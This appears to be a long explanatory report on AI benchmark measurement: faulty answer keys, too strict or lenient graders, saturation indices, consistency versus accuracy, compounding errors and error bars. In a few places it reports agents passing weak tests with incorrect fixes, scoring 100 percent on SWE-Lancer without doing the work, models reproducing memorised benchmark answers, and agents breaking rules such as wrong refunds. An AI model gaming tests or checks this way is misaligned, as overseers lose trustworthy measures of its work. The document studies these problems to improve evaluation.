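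Kulveit and colleagues object to treating "beats people" as "solved" for a different reason, which is that many AI systems work alongside people, and a system's score when working alone doesn't predict how well the pair will do. They cite one study in which people and AI together judged the quality of medical evidence with 89 to 96 percent accuracy, better than either alone. Another study found that making a system as accurate as possible can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. They recommend measuring how much more people achieve with a system than without it. This takes longer and costs more than running a benchmark, so they would reserve full tests with people mainly for systems close to release.

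A high percentage can be a poor score on a task where people almost never fail, such as driving. American police record roughly 6 million crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, so people complete more than 99.99 percent of 10-mile trips without a recorded crash. A self-driving car that completed 99 percent of such trips without a crash would crash about ten times in a year of 10,000 miles, hundreds of times as often as a human driver.

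Safety researchers count crashes, injuries and deaths per distance travelled. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimated about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles in 2024. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had covered about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By the company's own comparison, they had around 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

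Deaths are too rare for such a comparison. At the national rate, 127 million miles of human driving would lead to only about 1.5 deaths. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the national one.

The choice of human baseline also matters for self-driving cars. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a self-driving car can beat the average and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Kulveit and colleagues agree that self-driving cars need rigorous tests of their own, but note that people remain involved, because human drivers share the road and operators monitor the fleets. If self-driving cars replaced every driver in the United States and only matched the current death rate, roughly 39,000 people would still die each year.

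## Is 100 percent attainable on the benchmark?

The experts who took GPQA Diamond probably lost most of their points through their own mistakes, but they may have lost some to faulty questions. Even a flawless system would lose points on such questions, so the highest attainable score on a benchmark that contains them is below 100 percent.

If the answer key is wrong for 6 of a benchmark's 100 questions, a system that answers all 100 correctly scores 94 percent, because the grader marks 6 of its correct answers wrong.

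Another system that scores 94 may be flawless too. Or it may have missed 6 of the good questions and matched all 6 wrong answers in the key, perhaps because it saw the key during training or shares a misconception with the person who wrote it. In that case only 88 of its answers are really correct. In general, if the key is wrong for a share *e* of the questions and a system scores *s*, the share it really got right is between:

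s − e and s + e (or 100 percent, if that is lower)

A score of 97 on this benchmark should make a reader suspicious, because the system must have matched at least 3 wrong answers.

Errors in the answer key also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions, and two systems score 90 and 92 without matching any of the wrong answers. They appear to make 10 and 8 errors, so the second seems to make 20 percent fewer. But 6 of the errors counted against each system are mistakes in the key. The systems really make 4 and 2 errors, so the second makes half as many as the first.

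An ambiguous question lowers the highest attainable score by less than a wrong answer key does. If a question has two equally sensible readings, a flawless system will choose the one the question writer intended about half the time.

### Real errors among the bad questions

AI researchers have often stopped using a benchmark once models reached 90 or 95 percent, assuming that most of the remaining errors were due to flaws in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked that assumption on fifteen older benchmarks, which range from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension. They gave questions from each to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

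Errors in a benchmark can prevent a model that answers correctly from scoring 100 percent. One arithmetic problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. Another is inconsistent, with a farmer who has ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty by the end. Vendrow and colleagues kept 3,000 of the 3,662 questions they checked. More than half of those they removed came from a single benchmark of questions about pictures, while they found no faults in two logic benchmarks.

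Researchers who checked a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, removed 26 and corrected the answer to one, so 9 percent were faulty. Yet leading models were scoring about 95 percent on GSM8K, which would be impossible if every faulty question lost them a point. A model can still match the answer key if it reads an unclear question the way its author did, or if it has seen the answer before. The share of faulty questions therefore only shows how low the highest attainable score could be. The 9 percent also leaves out any faulty question on which all the models agreed with the answer key.

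On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. But the other failures were real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model answered every question correctly. For example, one question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen and regretted it because "it got full of ink." Most models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

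Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. GPT-6 Astra would presumably not confuse the pen with the coffee. But a model that can prove theorems may still get one easy question in 500 wrong, and nobody can measure an error rate that low with an answer key that is wrong on one question in 20.

Even a clean benchmark can't detect error rates that are too low for its size. A perfect score on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model's error rate is below about 1.1 percent. Testing the pharmacy's tolerance of 1 misread prescription in 10,000 would require about 30,000 prescriptions and an answer key with almost no mistakes.

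### How a search for hard questions finds wrong answers

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. To make sure the questions were hard, the organisers required contributors to try each one on several leading models first, and rejected any that the models answered correctly. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions that the models had failed to answer correctly went on to expert reviewers.

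This filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the key was wrong in 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts, and no model ever matched a wrong key. All 2,100 of those questions would pass the filter and make up 16 percent of the 13,000 questions that remained. The filter would make a rare fault common among the selected questions, as in the blood test example.

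Expert reviewers were supposed to catch mistakes in the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific research, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published papers and judged about 29 percent of them incorrect or misleading. Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, put the figure at 18 percent after its own check.

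In the most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were sound. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so the revised and undetermined questions, about three quarters of the total, should not all be counted as wrong.

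The audit also compared models' scores before and after the corrections, using only questions without images:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |

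The "changed" questions are those with a new question text or a new answer. In the table, GPT-5.2 gained about 38 points on these questions and 10 points overall, so they must be about 26 percent of the total. If a flawless system failed all of them in their original form, the highest possible score on the original benchmark would be about 74 percent. The true limit could be higher, since some of the changes only fixed formatting, or lower, since some of the 689 unsettled questions may also be faulty.

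After the corrections, GPT-5.2 did better on the changed questions than on the rest, where it scored about 40 percent. One likely reason is that many of the changed questions were never very hard and had passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. The corrections may also favour answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair faults. They tried to prevent this bias by having two teams of experts propose repairs independently and other experts make the final decision.

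The highest score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is now 54.8 percent. If the ceiling is near 74 percent, the model's own errors account for less than half of the remaining 45 percent. Scale Labs describes an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for researchers to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". It corrects faults but also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in score between the two versions will be hard to interpret.

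### Graders that are too strict or too lenient

Exam questions mostly need a correct key. When the answer is a computer program or a database, an automatic test usually decides whether it is right, and the test can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a system really succeeds on a share *a* of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share *r* of good work and accepts a share *w* of bad work:

score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

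If the grader rejects 10 percent of good work and accepts 20 percent of bad work, the scores are:

| Real success rate | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86.5% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 0% | 20% |

If a grader rejects 10 percent of correct answers (r) and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones (w), a perfect system scores 90 percent and a system that gets everything wrong scores 20 percent. The two errors nearly cancel out in the middle of the range, so scores there look accurate. The errors raise the scores of weak systems and lower those of strong ones, which shrinks the gap between them. Each point of real difference changes the score by only 1 − r − w, or 0.7 points, which is the grader's Youden's index.

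*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark whose main problem was excessive strictness. The benchmark requires AI agents to collect data from several sources, load it into one database and turn it into useful tables. In the original study, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 succeeded at 1 percent of the tables. When Zanoli and colleagues gave the same agent a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got 46 of the 203 tables right, or 22.7 percent.

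They then investigated 660 columns that didn't match the expected values. An AI model looked for the cause of each mismatch, and an engineer reviewed all of its findings. The agent was at fault for 442 columns and the benchmark for 218, or 33 percent:

- For 156 columns, the grading program rejected an equivalent answer. In one case the agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441, while the key had the same figure as a percentage, 4.41.
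- For 32 columns, the instructions were ambiguous. One asked how many matches a football team won in "the 2010 season", although football seasons run across two calendar years.
- For 30 columns, the expected values did not follow from any reasonable reading of the task. One column was meant to identify posts by the most influential user, but the key picked out users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th.

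Three engineers independently tried to work out the right values for those last 30 columns. On average, each pair agreed on only 58 percent, so Zanoli and colleagues removed the columns instead of guessing. They also repaired the grading program, and the same agent's score rose to 66 tables, or 32.5 percent.

That gain is smaller than the benchmark's one-third share of the mismatches might suggest, because a table passes only if every column matches, and most of the failed tasks that contained a benchmark fault also contained a mistake by the agent. The all-or-nothing rule also means that a few faults in the key can fail many tables. The tables average about 12 columns. If the key were wrong for a random 2 percent of columns, a flawless agent would fail about 22 percent of 12-column tables.

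The corrected benchmark probably still has a ceiling below 100 percent, because Zanoli and colleagues deliberately kept the ambiguous columns. They argue that agents should be able to handle vague instructions. That is reasonable for an agent that can ask what its user meant, but if an agent has to choose between two sensible readings, its score depends partly on luck.

### Why OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks

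SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests its fix has to pass. OpenAI cleaned up the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the 500 that seemed sound.

By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the bug description never mentions, so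 a correct fix with a different function name would fail.

The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the best models were already close to that.

But models can pass an unfair test if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description left out, which it had apparently learned from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce the original fixes or other details of some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores because it thought further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

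An audit of failed tasks is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it will miss most tests that are too lenient, because wrong answers pass them. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect fixes. They found larger problems in other benchmarks. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, weak tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any of the jobs.

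OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Its human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, which leaves 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3 percent means about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 105 of the broken tasks.

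Tests that accept incomplete work can't explain all of those passes, because reviewers chose such tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In at least 36 cases, the model passed a task whose main fault was something else, such as an unstated requirement, which it may have guessed or remembered.

### Two right answers out of two

Graders also need a rule for answers they can't read. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One task in them gives a model 1,000 questions about the underlying causes of software flaws. Google's Gemma-4 produced only two answers in a form that the grading program could read, and both were right. The program left unreadable answers out of the total:

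right answers ÷ readable answers = 2 ÷ 2 = 100 percent

right answers ÷ all questions = 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 percent

The first figure would put Gemma-4 at the top of any leaderboard and the second near the bottom, but neither is a good estimate of what the model knows about software flaws. Gemma-4 scored 70.9 percent when Berriche and colleagues standardised the test's settings and had a language model pick out the answers.

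The right denominator depends on how people will use the answers. If another program has to read them in a fixed format, an unreadable answer is a failure and 0.2 percent is a fair score. If a security analyst will read them, 70.9 percent is more relevant. The 100 percent score seems to have no use unless the report also states that it leaves out 998 questions. In another benchmark, a similar rule for leaving out answers raised the scores of nine of the ten models, and counting the unreadable answers as failures lowered those scores by a median of 56 points.

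Some settings made success almost impossible. The SecEval benchmark limited answers to five tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request returned an error message. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3 percent because the grader counted letters in some of the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 percent.

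### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching that limit, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

Their saturation index compares the top score, *s₁*, with the fifth-highest, *s₅*. It first estimates how much the gap between them could vary by chance on a benchmark with *n* questions:

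standard error = √( (s₁ × (1 − s₁) + s₅ × (1 − s₅)) ÷ √n )

It then divides the gap by the standard error and converts the result, *R*, to a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models have the same score and close to 0 if the gap between their scores is much larger than chance would produce.

On Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, the top score is 54.8 percent and the fifth is 44.5 percent. The standard error for 2,500 questions is about 9.9 points, so *R* is 1.03 and the index is 0.34, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as moderate saturation. The index is this high despite a 10-point gap on so many questions because their standard error formula divides by the square root of *n*, while the usual one divides by *n*. They chose this to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With the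 usual formula, the standard error is 1.4 points and the index is practically zero.

The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula, the ranking of their benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category, out of five.

Of 60 text-only benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high saturation index (at least 0.7), including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret.

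Akhtar and colleagues say that a saturated benchmark can mean its task is "solved" if the benchmark really measured the ability in question. Otherwise, the models may have reached the limits of the test. The researchers found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or questions leaked into training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks.

A valid benchmark may not be enough for someone who needs very few errors. Word problems are a reasonable test of grade-school arithmetic, and GSM8K looked saturated at about 95 percent, but Vendrow and colleagues found real model errors among the remaining 5 percent. To call the task solved, a researcher would have to check those remaining failures and find that the models were right.

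The index can also be high when scores are low. The formula uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models that all score 20 percent get an index of 1, just like five that all score 99. Akhtar and colleagues warn that such a cluster of low scores does not mean the task is solved, since a new kind of model may score higher. Zanoli and colleagues happened to produce a small example when they tested a second agent, also based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the corrected benchmark, each agent got a different set of 66 of the 203 tables right.

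## Does the system solve half the tasks, or every task half the time?

A score doesn't show which tasks a system solved, or whether it would solve the same ones if it tried again.

Suppose two systems both score 50 percent on 100 tasks. A steady system always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the other 50. An erratic system has a 50 percent chance of solving any task, each time it tries. After five attempts at every task, the results look like this:

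| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once (pass@5) | 50% | 97% |
| Tasks solved every time (pass^5) | 50% | 3% |

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* succeed is:

pass^k = p^k

For the erratic system this is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent.

### Which system is more useful?

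If answers can be checked easily and accurately, the erratic system is much more useful, because it solves 97 of the 100 tasks within five attempts, while the steady system gains nothing from trying again.

Without a checker, half of each system's answers are wrong. But someone who knows which 50 tasks the steady system solves can give it those and leave the other 50 to people. This doesn't work with the erratic system, because any of its answers could be wrong.

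If a person has to check the answers, the better choice depends on how long checking takes. Suppose checking an answer takes a quarter as long as doing the task. With up to five attempts per task, the erratic system needs about 194 checks, which take as long as 48 tasks, and leaves about 3 tasks for people to do themselves. The total is about 52 tasks' worth of work, compared with 50 for the steady system. Faster checking would favour the erratic system.

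Repeating a task can sometimes replace a checker. If the erratic system's wrong answers are all different, an answer that appears twice must be right, and at least two of five attempts are right 81 percent of the time. This doesn't work when an attempt has lasting effects, such as issuing an airline refund.

The steady system's advantage also depends on whether users can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. Sometimes the type of task is a good clue. On the benchmark of office and customer service work in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32 percent, but it passed 69 percent of its attempts at online shop tasks and only 8 percent of its attempts at car insurance tasks. If the failures have nothing visible in common, a user with a new task is no better off than with the erratic system.

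### Two models with almost the same score

The benchmark has 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. It passes only if the final records are right and it has changed nothing else. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task:

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed all 20 times |
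|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on average, but GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the steady system. About 80 percent of its successes came on tasks it passed every time, compared with 31 percent for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 passed 94 percent of the tasks at least once, so on about three quarters of them it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customers, whose replies can also differ between runs.

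An average score can stay the same while the results on individual tasks change. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated a set of tasks, each model's average barely moved, because gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others. One agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time. Scores on *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, were two to three times higher when one success in three attempts was enough than when all three attempts had to succeed.

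Unreliable online services can widen this gap. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' calls to these services fail or stall at random, at rates of up to 60 percent. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply.

As with pass@k, researchers have to estimate pass^k separately for each task, because putting the average score into the formula would give 3 percent even for the steady system. The formula also tends to overestimate pass^k for a single task when the success rate comes from only a few runs. If a model succeeds in 15 of 20 runs, the formula gives 0.75^5, or 24 percent. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) recommend calculating the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain only successes, which is 19 percent in this example.

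### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

The most detailed study of this question is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 questions require agents to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

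Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. If *p* is the share of those runs that succeeded on a task, then:

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The steady system would score 1. The erratic system would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. An agent that does nothing also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

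Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures in the study. The overall reliability score averages three broader ones:

- Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether its costs stay about the same.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools break, data formats change or somebody rephrases the request.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. It equals 1 minus the average squared gap between the two, so an agent that is 80 percent sure loses 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

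Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their behaviour vary more. Most models handled broken tools well, but many lost accuracy when a request was reworded.

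Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Predicting specific failures is what would help a company divide work between an agent and its staff. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every task and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person choose which answers to check.

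### Why severe failures stay out of the average

The study also measured how often agents broke rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm each violation could do. The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Rabanser and colleagues report it separately because an average can hide rare disasters.

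For example, an agent that deletes a customer database in 1 percent of its runs, and otherwise breaks no rules, would get a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three measures, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85 and make the agent look more reliable.

### How strong is the evidence?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks with one harness each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and made subjective choices about what to measure. They also turned off the usual randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in normal use. The τ-bench score covers only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost 4 points.

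The predictability measure also depends partly on accuracy, since an agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. But this dependence would make reliability rise with accuracy, so it can't explain why reliability rose so little.

Reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would take agents to 100 percent reliability in three years. They doubt that projection because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

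### Will reliability follow from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In their blog post, they estimate that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need to reach 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

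Some newer results support the objection. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks that involve requesting and changing data through online services. Every model solved between 85 and 92 percent of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42 to 86 percent. The leading models were the most consistent. The share they solved all five times was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average score. If a model with an 88 percent average had the same chance on every task, it would solve only 53 percent of them five times in a row. The leading models must therefore have failed mostly on the same tasks each time.

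GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have similar accuracy but differ greatly in consistency, which is evidence against the objection. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how consistent a particular model will be, even though capability and reliability seem to improve together on some tasks.

Developers can also train for reliability directly. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. The training raised its average score from 52 to 61 percent, but did not clearly change the share of tasks it could solve at least once in five or 20 attempts. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve.

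Some failures will remain however capable models become, because the request doesn't contain enough information. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove. If four answers are equally likely and the request rules out two, it removes one of the two bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 50 percent for a model of any size. An agent can raise the ceiling by asking the customer a question if the customer knows the answer, but not if correctness is a matter of taste, as with a poem.

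### Small errors add up over a long task

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If every step of a task has to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing *t* steps is:

success rate = p^t

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37 to 90 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a system can complete with a success rate of *s*:

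number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At a 50 percent success rate, this is about 69 steps for a system that gets 99 percent of steps right and 693 for one that gets 99.9 percent right. (Other researchers measure task length in human working time instead of steps.)

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. Sinha and colleagues used a very simple task to test how well this describes real models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by the 15th. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, 86 percent would have been.

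One reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, models became less accurate on later ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In a version where the model had to add up many numbers at once, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy. By the formula, that is about one error in 10,000 steps.

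The formula can also underestimate success. Wan and colleagues built chains of up to 20 subtasks from tasks they had also tested separately. Multiplying the separate success rates gave a predicted completion rate of 41 percent for the 20-subtask chains, but the models completed 74 percent, excluding chains that no model ever passed. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Success on different subtasks was probably also correlated, since a model that does well early in a chain tends to do well later too.

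### What changes when a system corrects itself

An agent that notices a mistake can often fix it. If it makes an error on 1 percent of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 percent of steps end in a lasting error. This raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 percent.

Checks along the way can have a similar effect. Suppose a 100-step task has ten stages of ten steps, with 99 percent success per step. Each stage succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a perfect checker examines every stage and the agent may repeat a failed one once, each stage succeeds about 99 percent of the time and the whole task 91 percent. Retrying only works for stages the agent can undo, so the agent should check an email before sending it.

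The checker also has to catch errors that the agent missed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, as the three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did in Hanabi.

### How many trials does a claim of reliability need?

As the GSM8K example showed, a run without failures doesn't prove that a system never fails. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that the trials can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

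highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no failures, the error rate is probably below 1 percent. A single failure means that the system needs more trials to support the same claim:

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
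| Below 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,500 |

Demonstrating the 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues want for autonomous agents would therefore take 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a failure. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half of what 99.9 percent accuracy allows, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

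The trials also have to resemble the work the system will do. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim means little unless it defines what counts as a failure, states the operating conditions and gives evidence. They add that any change to the model, its instructions or its tools may invalidate the old evidence, so the company has to test the affected parts again. A company that updates its agent every month might need thousands of new trials each time.

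### The error bar on a score

For scores that are not close to 0 or 100 percent, researchers usually report a margin of error. If a system scores *p* on *n* independent tasks, with one attempt at each:

margin of error (95 percent confidence) ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 80 percent, the margins are roughly:

| Tasks in the benchmark | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 26 (the corrected τ-bench tasks) | ±15 points |
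| 165 (GAIA) | ±6 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | ±3.5 points |
| 2,500 (Humanity's Last Exam) | ±1.6 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 100 percent, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong for a small benchmark. The rule of three is a better guide in that case.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks can be more precise than these margins suggest. Suppose one system scores 80 percent and another 83 percent on the same 500 tasks. If they had taken separate sets of tasks, the margin on the difference would be about ±4.8 points, too wide to tell them apart. But suppose they agree on all but 35 tasks, of which the first solves 10 and the second solves the other 25. The margin is then only ±2.3 points, so the second system is probably better.

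Running the same tasks again is no substitute for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a system that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and averaged 48 percent. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a margin of about ±5 points. The correct margin for its performance on similar tasks was about ±14. They separate the two sources of uncertainty like this:

variance of the average = (V + W ÷ N) ÷ M

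Here *M* is the number of tasks, *N* the number of attempts at each, *V* the variance in true success rates between tasks, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts reduce only the part that comes from *W*.

With one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, both systems described at the start have a margin of error of about ±10 points. Five attempts at each task would narrow the erratic system's margin to ±4.4 points, because its results vary only from one attempt to the next. The steady system's margin would stay at ±10, because the extra attempts add no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

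The number of independent tasks can also be smaller than it looks. The 20-subtask chains in APIFlow-Bench took place in only 11 simulated settings. GPT-5.5 scored highest on these chains, at 72.7 percent over 55 runs, but its 90 percent confidence interval ran from 45.5 to 90.9 percent and overlapped with those of all 18 other models.

All these margins hold only if the tasks are a random sample of the work people care about. If a benchmark leaves out the hardest tenth of that work, running more attempts or adding more tasks of the same kind will not correct the score.

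## Does the benchmark stand for the class of tasks?

Suppose a benchmark covers 70 percent of the work in some job, and a system scores 90 percent on it. If the system fails at everything the benchmark leaves out, it can do 63 percent of the work. If it succeeds at all of that too, it can do 93 percent. In general, when a benchmark leaves out a share *m* of the work and a system scores *s*, its success rate on all the work is between:

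s × (1 − m) and s × (1 − m) + m

Even this range assumes that the benchmark fairly represents the part it covers. A score on a set of items is a good estimate for a whole class of tasks only if:

- Somebody has defined the class, so that people can tell which tasks belong to it.
- The items are a fair sample, with each kind of task as common as it is in real work.
- The system didn't see the answers during training.
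- The test conditions match those in real use, including who asks, what information they give and who judges the result.

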